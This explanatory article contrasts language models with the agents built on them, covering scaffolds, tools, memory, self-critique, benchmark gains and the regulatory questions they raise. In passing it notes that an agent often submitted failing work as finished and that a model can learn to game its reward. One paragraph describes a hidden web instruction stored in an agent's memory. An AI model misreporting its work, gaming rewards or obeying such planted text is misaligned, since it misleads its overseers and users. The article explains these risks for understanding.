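# Do rules written for AI models cover the agents built on them?

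## What is the difference between a language model and an agent built on it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks in several steps. The model on its own takes in text and produces more text. In an agent, ordinary software runs commands, feeds the results back to the model and repeats this until the task ends. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness.

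The distinction matters for regulation because much AI law applies based on properties of the model alone, mainly the computing power used to train it. Adding a scaffold does not change that figure, but it can greatly change what the model accomplishes. The safety policies of the main AI companies depend chiefly on dangerous capabilities, which the companies test for, and the scaffold used in a test can affect the results.

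### One call to a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the input text, or prompt, into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model uses these to produce new tokens, one at a time, and software converts the new tokens back into text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both input and output.

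A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. A user sees one conversation, but the program makes a series of separate calls, each containing the whole transcript so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells programmers to send the full history every time, and notes that they can make up the model's earlier "replies" in it. Anthropic is also testing a service that briefly stores the conversation on its own servers, but this storage is outside the model and doesn't change its weights.

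A small bug illustrates what a language model can do in a single call. The bug was in kernS, a function in the Python algebra library SymPy that turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that kernS crashed on the text (2\*x)/(x-1) with a "referenced before assignment" error for the variable kern, which means the function used kern before giving it a value. The report became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses it as an example of a well-specified task.

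Suppose a programmer pastes the bug report and the relevant file into a prompt. The model returns a patch, which is text listing the lines to change. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used nearly this set-up as a baseline, with a search program to pick the files. The patch may well be right, but the file on the programmer's disk hasn't changed, and nobody has run anything. One tempting patch gives kern an empty string as its starting value, which makes the error message go away. But Python counts the empty string as part of every string, so the line that crashed, which tests whether kern occurs in the text, would now come out true for this input whether it should or not. A single call doesn't include a test run that could reveal this, so the programmer has to apply the patch, run the code, and start a new call with whatever went wrong.

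### Adding the scaffold, part by part

The first part is a set of instructions that the scaffold places before the user's message, even if that message is a single sentence. According to Bolin, the instructions in Codex include general guidance for the specific model, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the folder it is working in.

The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When the model's output contains a request in the right format, the scaffold runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt for the next call. The model only produces text, so whoever controls the scaffold decides which requests take effect. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a programmer can approve some tools in advance and block others. If a request is blocked, the model receives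 a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Scaffolds can also impose smaller restrictions. The editing tool that Yang and colleagues built, for example, rejects edits with invalid syntax.

Once a model has tools, it can run in a loop in which its output leads to an action, the scaffold returns the outcome, and the next call to the model starts from that outcome. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this cycle as plan, act, observe and repeat, and treats it as what separates an agent from a prompt or a fixed workflow. The study also reserves "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory attached to it. Others, such as *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, use the two words interchangeably. In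 this wider sense, "scaffold" covers everything around the model.

During a task, the growing transcript serves as a kind of memory. When it gets too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Neither version need outlast the session, but an agent can also have persistent memory, which is information it stores outside the model's weights and can read again in later sessions. For example, an agent that worked on SymPy last week might find a note on how to run its tests. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several forms of persistent memory. The simplest is a text file of notes, parts of which the scaffold copies into the prompt. A more complex form converts each note and the current question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's.

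A self-critique loop sends the model's output back for review and revision. The reviewer can be the same model, called again with instructions to look for faults, or an outside check such as a set of tests. *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) describes a loop for fixing bugs. The agent makes a first attempt, a second stage condenses the long record of that attempt into guidance, and the agent tries again using that guidance.

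Finally, the loop has to end, usually when the model produces an answer with no tool request in it. Most scaffolds can also limit the number of turns or the amount spent. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude runs some failing tests, reads two files, then edits one and runs the tests again, successfully. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped it just before the edit. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per bug, and once a run went over that, their software submitted whatever edits existed.

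### The same bug with an agent

An agent could work on the kernS report with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Anthropic has published extracts from such an agent's run on a SWE-bench task, using a 2024 version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A run on the kernS bug would probably go much the same way.

The model's first output is a request to list the project's folders, and the scaffold returns the listing. The next is a request to create a short script that calls kernS on (2\*x)/(x-1). The scaffold runs the script when the model requests it. The script crashes, and the error message is included in the prompt for the next call. The agent then reads the function, edits it, and runs the script again. If the edit is the careless patch with the empty string, the script might print a wrong expression, or it might print the right one even though the patch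 would fail on another input. A cautious agent would also run the rest of SymPy's tests. In Anthropic's example, the model took 12 steps before submitting its fix, and on other tasks it took more than a hundred.

The benchmark then grades the result with tests that the agent has not seen. For kernS, one test checks that the function returns 2\*x/(x-1), and others check that the edit has not broken anything. The loop can only correct errors that a check inside it has found. Anthropic found that its agent often submitted work as finished even though the work failed the benchmark's tests.

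The weights are the same in both versions of the story. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) groups the differences between a model and an agent into inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The first three are easy to see here. The agent's inputs include file listings and error messages as well as a person's request. Its outputs change files. Its interactions are a dozen calls, each depending on what the last one did.

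### The agent as θ and Σ

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put all this into a short formula. An agent is a pair

A = (θ, Σ)

where θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. The scaffold in turn has four components,

Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here p is the prompts and instructions, m is the memory and the rules for saving and retrieving it, T is the set of tools and the formats for calling them, and g is the remaining control logic. This control logic includes stopping rules, self-critique loops, and safety constraints, such as requiring a person to approve certain commands.

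The agent's behaviour is then a probability distribution over its next action a:

π(a | X; θ, Σ)

X is the temporary state of the current run, such as the working plan, and it normally disappears when the task ends. The formula includes both θ and Σ because behaviour depends on both. In the kernS story, Σ is nearly empty in the first version and full in the second, while θ stays the same.

Ren and colleagues also attach a time index to each symbol, since either part of the pair can change. Changing θ takes further training, which is comparatively slow and expensive, but changing Σ can be as easy as editing a file. An agent can do this itself by saving a note or rewriting its own instructions. After six months of use, it may have the same θ but a rather different Σ.

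### Base models, compute and elicitation

The term "base model" causes some confusion because engineers use it in two senses. Yang and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo the "base" model of their agent, meaning the trained model that the agent runs on, and *SIA* uses the term in the same way. That model has usually been through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions, use tools and decline some requests. Other engineers use "base model" to mean a model before post-training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) has both kinds in one experiment. It gives an agent a base model in the second sense and ten hours on a single graphics processor to post-train it. In one run, the agent was Claude Opus 4.5 with the scaffold Claude Code, and it trained a small model from Google's Gemma family. The first sense is the useful one for questions about rules, because the model that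 a company rents out has nearly always been post-trained.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute that triggers a legal rule, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Inference compute is the computing power used each time someone runs the finished model.

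Training compute is a property of θ, while inference compute depends heavily on the scaffold Σ, which determines how many calls are made and how long the prompts are. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), one version of the scaffold made Codex stop and report when it ran into difficulty. On the ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze benchmarks, this version used more tokens (weighted by cost) than the plain one in every comparison, even though the model and its reasoning setting were the same.

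Elicitation is the effort people put into prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning (a little extra training) to bring out what a model can do. Testers sometimes want to keep it low. For example, the organisers of SWE-bench compare language models by running each one in the same bare loop, called mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line. This loop is still a scaffold, because tasks like these need one even when the aim is to test the model itself.

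### Two kinds of rule and three cases

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components into an application that people can use. By these definitions, an agent is a system. Rules can apply at either level. A model-level rule applies because of a property of the base model, or gives the model's developer a duty concerning that model. An example is a requirement to test any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. A system-level rule applies because of the assembled product, its purpose or its use, as would a rule for all software that screens job applicants, whatever model it runs on.

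Such rules could bind different people depending on who holds θ, who wrote Σ and who deploys the agent, as three cases show.

In the first case, a start-up sells a bug-fixing agent built on a rented frontier model (one of the most capable available). The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and the start-up's software sends each call there over the internet. The start-up may write more or less of the scaffold itself. Anthropic, for instance, offers direct access to its models for people who build their own loop, a kit for putting Claude Code's loop inside another product, and a ready-made harness that runs on managed infrastructure. The agent's commands may run on a customer's machine, which the developer can't access, but when every call includes the full history, the text of the agent's work passes through the developer's servers.

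The second case is an individual who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are public, and runs it with a published scaffold. Such scaffolds are easy to find. LiteLLM's *mini-swe-agent* page describes one that is 100 lines of Python and works with many models. The code of OpenAI's Codex scaffold is also public, and Bolin notes that users can connect it to any server that follows the same interface. So one group trained the model, another wrote the scaffold, and the individual combined them, perhaps without either group knowing. If everything runs on the individual's own machine, no call passes through the developer's servers. The individual can also fine-tune the model, which changes θ.

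In the third, a developer builds an agent on an unreleased model and uses it inside the company to write code or run experiments. The same organisation holds the weights, writes the scaffold and uses the agent. It has no customers for the agent, and people outside may not know the model exists.

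## How do tools, memory and self-critique extend what a model can do?

The scaffold Σ can give a model things its weights θ do not contain. A tool can fetch a fact or change a file, persistent memory can keep a lesson from one session to the next, and a self-critique loop can catch a mistake before it does harm. Researchers published the basic designs for all of these between late 2022 and late 2023, using models much weaker than today's. Later models no longer have some of the failures these researchers recorded, but others remain.

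### Tools

A language model asked to divide 400 by 1,400 produces the digits its training makes likely. These may be wrong, but a calculator gets them right. The model's weights also can't contain today's date or this morning's news.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described a way to add tools without further training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Each example repeated a cycle of thought, action and observation. The actions and observations are the tool requests and results of any agent loop. A thought is a line of reasoning, which can be any text and which the agent can write at any step. It has no effect outside the transcript, but it matters because it stays in the prompt for later calls.

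For factual questions, the agent had three actions: retrieving the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, finding the next sentence in that article that contained a given phrase, and submitting an answer. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a run of this loop on the question of which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from *Grown-Ups* is best known for. The model first planned to look up both programmes. A search for *Grown-Ups* returned a cast of six, but the search for the sitcom found nothing under that exact title, so the agent had to try something else.

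The results were mixed. On Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, Yao and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy for the loop and 56.3% for the same model reasoning step by step without search. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more articles, the loop did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. The team read 200 of the HotpotQA runs and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the wrong answers without search and none with it. But faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures without search to 47% with the loop, partly because the agent would get stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of the loop's failures followed a search that found nothing useful. The best result on HotpotQA, 35.1%, came from running the loop and, if it had no answer after seven steps, falling back on a majority vote among answers that the model reasoned out without searching.

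*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for such gains. On simulated household tasks, the study traced the agent's success to worked examples that closely resembled the test task, not to mixing thoughts with actions. Changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. This counts against the idea that the loop makes a model better at planning, but it doesn't dispute the simpler benefit that a search adds new facts to the prompt.

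A model can also learn tool use through training. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did this with GPT-J, a small open model of 6.7 billion parameters, and almost no human labelling. Their method has four steps:

1. A prompt with a few examples gets the model to insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text.
2. Software runs every call and records the result.
3. A filter keeps only the calls that help the model predict the text that follows.
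4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the text with the surviving calls in it.

The filter compares two losses, a loss being a measure of how badly the model predicts some text. L⁺ is the loss on the following words when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss when it sees no call, or the call without a result, whichever is smaller. A call survives if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

for a chosen threshold τ. Suppose a web page reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call that returns 0.29 just before "29%" would make those characters much easier to predict, so it would stay in.

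On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the trained model scored 40.4%, compared with 7.5% for plain GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. On questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, a calendar tool helped raise the score from 3.9% to 27.3%. Even with Wikipedia search, the model scored below GPT-3 on general knowledge, which Schick and colleagues attribute to a crude search engine and to the model being unable to rephrase a failed query. The model also couldn't feed one tool's output into another, so it couldn't use its tools to look up today's date and then a fact about that date.

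Calculators and search engines only return information, but other tools let a model take actions. Yao and colleagues also tried their loop on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request, and on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Given one or two worked examples, the agent beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 10 percentage points on WebShop and 34 on ALFWorld. A useless search wastes a step, but buying the wrong item in a real shop costs money and might be hard to undo, as might deleting the wrong file.

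### Memory

The first release of GPT-4 in 2023 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 140 short chat messages. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) works around this kind of limit with paging, a technique operating systems have long used to run programs that need more memory than the computer has. The operating system keeps most of the data on disk and copies pieces into main memory as the program needs them. In MemGPT, the context window serves as main memory.

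MemGPT's prompt contains fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Two databases sit outside the prompt, one with every past message and one for documents and longer notes. The model moves text between these places by requesting functions, as it would with any other tool. When the prompt fills about 70% of the window, the software adds a warning so the model can save whatever matters. At 100%, the software removes about half a window's worth of old messages and replaces them with a summary, which it writes from the previous summary and the removed messages. The originals stay in the message database, where the model can search for them.

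Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly with a summary of those sessions and 92.5% with MemGPT. MemGPT could search the full record, so the comparison partly measures how much the summary left out. Another test used 140 pairs of long codes, where looking up one code gives another, which may itself need looking up. All the pairs fitted in GPT-4's window, so missing information is a less likely explanation for the results. On its own, GPT-4 scored zero once a chain had three extra links. With MemGPT, it followed chains of up to four extra links without trouble, because it made one lookup at a time instead of tracing the whole chain in a single answer.

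MemGPT failed mostly because the model didn't make the searches it needed. The model often stopped paging through results before it reached the right document, and the system did much worse with GPT-3.5, which was poor at requesting functions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways such designs go wrong. The agent can load irrelevant records, which waste space in the context window, or it can archive too much and suffer "memory blindness", where nothing in the prompt indicates that a crucial fact exists. MemGPT has since developed into a platform called Letta, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists several successors that borrow more from operating systems, including one that groups memories by the subgoal they served.

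An agent can store skills as well as facts. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by writing short programs with GPT-4. The researchers had access to GPT-4 only over the internet and never changed its weights. In one call, GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and in another it writes a program for the task. Software runs the program in the game and returns any errors, and GPT-4 revises the code, for up to four rounds. In a separate call, GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, the program goes into a library, indexed by a description of what it does. For each new task, the scaffold puts the five most relevant programs into the prompt, and new programs can call old ones.

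Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the best of the other agents in the comparison. To test whether its library of programs was useful elsewhere, Wang and colleagues took away the agent's possessions, put it in a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With the library, it completed all 12 runs, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without it, Voyager completed 11 runs and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had failed all 12 runs. AutoGPT then completed four, so the programs improved the performance of a scaffold that had played no part in writing them. The library did not make up for a weaker model, though. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code instead of GPT-4, Voyager found less than a fifth as many items.

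Learning from experience without changing the weights has become a large field. The memory survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues covers 218 papers from 2023 to 2025. It describes a pattern in which an agent keeps records of past tasks, extracts general facts and procedures from them, and saves the procedures as "skills", explicit files that it can revise and other agents can use. The bug-fixing method from the previous section applies the same principle within a single task, with the agent condensing its first attempt into guidance for a second. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the scaffold are easier to reverse than changes to the model. A developer can delete a harmful note but has no comparably simple way to remove one lesson from a model's weights.

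Stored text can go out of date. Last week's note on how to run SymPy's tests will mislead the model if the project switches to a different command. MemGPT lets the model overwrite an old fact, but the model must connect the new information with the old entry and request the edit. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* cites a benchmark, LongMemEval, that treats finding the right record, updating knowledge, reasoning about time and declining to answer as separate parts of long-term memory.

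Someone could also plant a false memory on purpose. MemGPT saves every incoming message and indefinitely keeps those it removes from the context window. If an agent with similar memory reads a web page containing a hidden instruction, it might store the instruction and retrieve it weeks later, in a session where nobody has opened the page. By then, the instruction could look like one of the agent's own notes. Voyager has a partial defence because it checks each program before adding it to its skill library. But that check was sometimes wrong, and a bad entry can spread between agents that share skills. Memory may also make an agent behave somewhat differently after a few months of use than it did when it was tested as new.

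### Self-critique

The simplest self-critique loop uses one model and three prompts. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote it as follows, where M is the model, x is the task, y is an answer and ‖ joins pieces of text together:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

The model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and then writes a new answer with access to all the earlier attempts and feedback. The loop ends when the model finds nothing more to fix, or after four rounds. In one example, the model was asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to N, and it first wrote a program that added them one at a time. In its feedback, it described this as slow and recommended the formula N(N+1)/2, which it used in the next version.

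The self-critique loop worked well where quality was a matter of taste. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined chat replies to its originals 74.6% of the time. In mathematics, the loop raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

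Shinn and colleagues combined self-critique with memory in a system called Reflexion. An agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent starts again with the last few reflections in its prompt. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug before finding the lamp, tried to use the lamp in the wrong place and failed. The model wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the next attempt the agent went straight there, took the mug and turned on the lamp, which completed the task. Over repeated attempts, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games. The evaluator for these games was a crude rule that stopped an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. On WebShop, the reflections were unhelpful, and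 the researchers stopped after four attempts with no sign of improvement.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that, contrary to what these results suggested, models mostly could not find and fix their own mistakes on reasoning problems. The paper examined intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer with no outside information. Some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, had used the answer key to decide when to stop. That prevents the model from changing a correct answer, and on a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, its score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's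 score on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after another. Rewording the review prompt in several ways did not change the overall pattern.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also objected that a loop calls the model several times, so a fair comparison would give a simpler method the same number of calls. On the maths problems, three copies of a model that criticised each other's answers over two rounds scored 83.0%, using nine responses. A majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Their other objection was to unclear first prompts. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, the model had to write text that included a long list of given concepts. When they stated this requirement clearly at the start, the first answer scored 81.8, well above the 67.0 that Self-Refine had reported after its loop. Applying the loop to these answers lowered the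 score to 75.1.

Recent models correct themselves better, though unevenly. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark study, found that self-correction brought significant gains with or without outside resources, but that the gains were steadier with them. A survey from the same month, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports that some leading models still struggle to correct themselves without help. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes the usual self-correction techniques as brittle and suited mostly to large models that already reason well.

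*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed current evidence on self-correction without outside feedback. It tested five models or model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro. Averaged over the models, a second look improved results on every benchmark. The gains were by far the largest on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a long formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, one clause at a time. Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on these puzzles, and Haiku went from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answer to a wrong one.

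Haiku, by contrast, scored slightly lower after reviewing its answers to a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, so its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. It lost more than a third of its correct answers this way. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and did worse as a result. Of the objections from 2023, the flat claim that models can't correct their reasoning no longer holds, but the worry that review makes right answers wrong still holds for some models and tasks. The objection about extra computation remains open, since Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first answer, not with a vote among several.

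### Running a test and asking for an opinion

A model that reviews its own answer uses the same weights that produced it. If training left it with a false belief about how Python treats an empty string, it can write a faulty patch and then approve it because of the same belief. Running the patch can expose the mistake, because Python's behaviour doesn't depend on what the model believes, and an error message gives the model information it didn't have.

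Shinn and colleagues measured the separate effects of testing and reflection on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt. When it reflected on its code and revised it without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it had no reliable sign of when to stop and kept damaging programs that already worked. When it ran tests but wrote no reflections, it stayed at 60%. With both, it solved 68%, so on these problems the tests helped only when GPT-4 also reasoned about why its code had failed them.

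But the model had written those tests itself, and they could be wrong too. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, only about 1% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong. On a similar set called MBPP, the figure was 16%, and Reflexion solved 77.1% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 80.1% solved with a single attempt. Of the programs that failed the model's tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct.

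Many arrangements fall between a pure opinion and an independent test. Voyager's judge is a language model, but its prompt includes the agent's state in the game, such as what it is carrying. Without that judge, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. The judge could still make mistakes, and once failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. The SAT puzzles in the study by Stav and colleagues are closer to an independent test. The model does the checking alone, but the formula determines what counts as correct, and each part of the check is simple.

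Models can fail to make full use of feedback, even when it is good. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models high-quality feedback over several rounds of reasoning problems and found that their scores levelled off below what they should have been able to reach. The researchers could reduce this effect but not remove it, and they did not find the cause.

### A task with 20 steps

Checking matters more as tasks get longer, because small chances of error add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

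0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now add a checker that catches 80% of the errors. When it catches one, the software undoes the step and the agent tries once more, again with a 95% chance. A step can now succeed at once, or it can fail, get caught and succeed on the retry:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.79

With the same weights, the model goes from finishing about a third of such tasks to nearly four fifths. This takes 20 checks per task and, on average, fewer than one extra attempt. The figures are made up for illustration, and the result depends on three assumptions: errors are independent, so a failed step is no harder than any other when the agent retries it; the checker never raises a false alarm; and the software can undo every step. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions fails while the others hold.

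| Situation | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 36% |
| Checker and one clean retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Errors not independent: a retry works only half the time | 97% | 54% |
| False alarms on 10% of correct steps, half of which the agent then spoils | 94% | 29% |
| Five of the 20 steps impossible to undo | 95% or 98.8% | 65% |

The assumption of independence is the least realistic. An agent that fails a step because it has misunderstood the code will probably misunderstand it again, and if retries never work, the checker adds nothing. A checker that shares the agent's misunderstanding also catches fewer errors. If it caught 20% of them instead of 80%, the task would succeed about 44% of the time. But dependence between different steps can raise the overall success rate above 36% even with no checker, because if mistakes cluster in a few hopeless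 tasks, more of the other tasks will be free of them.

False alarms do the most damage in the table, leaving the agent worse off than with no checker. Retrying the step from scratch after a false alarm would do little harm, since the retry would succeed 95% of the time. The harm comes when the agent accepts the alarm and rewrites something that was right. In this example, the checker's benefit disappears once the agent spoils 4% of its correct steps. Haiku's rate was far above 4% on the multiple-choice questions and zero on SAT.

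A coding agent can restore a file from an earlier version, but it can't take back an email or a payment. A checker can still help with steps that can't be undone if it runs before they take effect, which is one reason for a scaffold to require a person's approval for certain commands.

### Training models together with their scaffolds

The early designs got their behaviour from prompts and control software. Developers now train much of that behaviour into the model's weights. They run the model in a loop with tools, score the results, and adjust the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

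In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. Prompting these models to loop through thoughts and actions worked worse than any of the alternatives tested. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful runs of the loop, it became the best method. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat the prompted model with 62 billion, whichever prompting method the larger model used.

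Toolformer provides small but direct evidence that training a model to use tools can build some of the tools' ability into its weights. After training, Schick and colleagues switched off the tools and tested the model on arithmetic problems. It scored 14.8%, whereas a copy trained on the same text without any tool calls scored 9.6%. Training on thousands of calculations and their results had apparently taught the model some arithmetic. But most of the improvement still required the calculator, which raised the score to 40.4%.

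Newer methods use reinforcement learning, where the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, several of them train a model specifically to review and revise its own work. One method, DeepTool, rewards each turn of thinking, acting and observing, not only the final answer. Another scores individual reasoning steps, because a model can learn to game its reward by correcting itself over and over. Huang, Zhang and colleagues find the same trend in their survey of memory, with trained policies replacing handwritten rules about what to keep in the context window.

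A model with this training may check its work before it answers, even if the scaffold has no critique loop. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the small gains they saw in Gemini Pro, the strongest model they tested, although it also had fewer errors left to fix. In the pair (θ, Σ), a procedure that a programmer once had to write into the control logic g has become part of θ.

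Training of this kind can also fit a model to a particular scaffold, so it may do less well with different tools or a different format for requesting them. Toolformer couldn't chain tools because its training examples contained no chained calls, and the exact wording of an input could change whether it called a tool.

Training can't build everything a scaffold provides into a model's weights. A model can learn when to search and how to take useful notes, but its weights can't contain tomorrow's search results or notes from a customer's project that hasn't started. However well a model has learned to edit files, it can't change one until somebody connects it to a file-editing tool.

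## How much does the scaffold add, and does the effect shrink as models improve?

To measure what a scaffold contributes, researchers hold the model (θ) fixed, change the software around it (Σ) and compare the scores. The results range from no detectable difference to a gap of 28 percentage points in accuracy, and the cost of an equally good result can differ a hundredfold. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, which can be a model with no tools, a bare loop or a finished commercial product.

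### Counting gains in training compute

Ten points on an arithmetic test and ten points on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, got round this by converting gains into training compute. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP scores p on a benchmark, and an enhancement such as a tool or a scaffold raises its score to p\*. Let C′ be the training compute that would bring a model without the enhancement to the same p\*. The compute-equivalent gain is then

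CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as five times the training compute would have. The definition assumes efficient training in both cases, meaning that no smaller amount of compute would give the same score.

Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and other tools, illustrates the calculation. C is the compute that went into the 6.7-billion-parameter model. C′ is unknown because nobody trained larger and larger versions of that model without tools, but GPT-3 provides a lower bound. It had no tools and scored lower on arithmetic despite taking about 20 times as much compute to train, so C′ is larger than about 20C and the gain is above about 20. The extra training for tool use took about 0.1% of C. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 stayed ahead, so Davidson and colleagues compared Toolformer with a weaker model, OPT, which was trained with about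 7C, and the lower bound there is only about 7.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5. The largest gain, more than 3,900 for following instructions, came from post-training, which changes θ. The survey had enough data for one estimate of scaffolds in the narrower sense. LATS, an agent that searches through many possible solutions, had a gain above 10 on the HumanEval programming exercises compared with a prompt containing a few examples, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute. Davidson and colleagues took all these numbers from other people's papers and put little confidence in any single one. They also note that an enhancement usually helps with one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

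In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measured the contributions of post-training and scaffolding separately. It used 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. In a simple scaffold that could only run commands and Python code, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before post-training, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR puts the rise at 26 points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

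METR then gave the agent tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant, because each figure had a margin of error of six points. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did worse than METR's simplest one.

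METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without post-training, so the 26 points may be too high. The 8 points may be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and didn't try several well-known techniques. Those 8 points also measure the gain from making a simple agent more elaborate, since every version in the experiment already had a loop and a command line.

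### Commercial scaffolds and bare loops

Companies have since put much more work into scaffolds for programming, and in February 2026 METR checked whether this had made its own scaffolds obsolete. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, here a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which METR designed. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the best one.

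Neither commercial product did significantly better. METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and repeats the comparison in each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but doesn't rule out chance.

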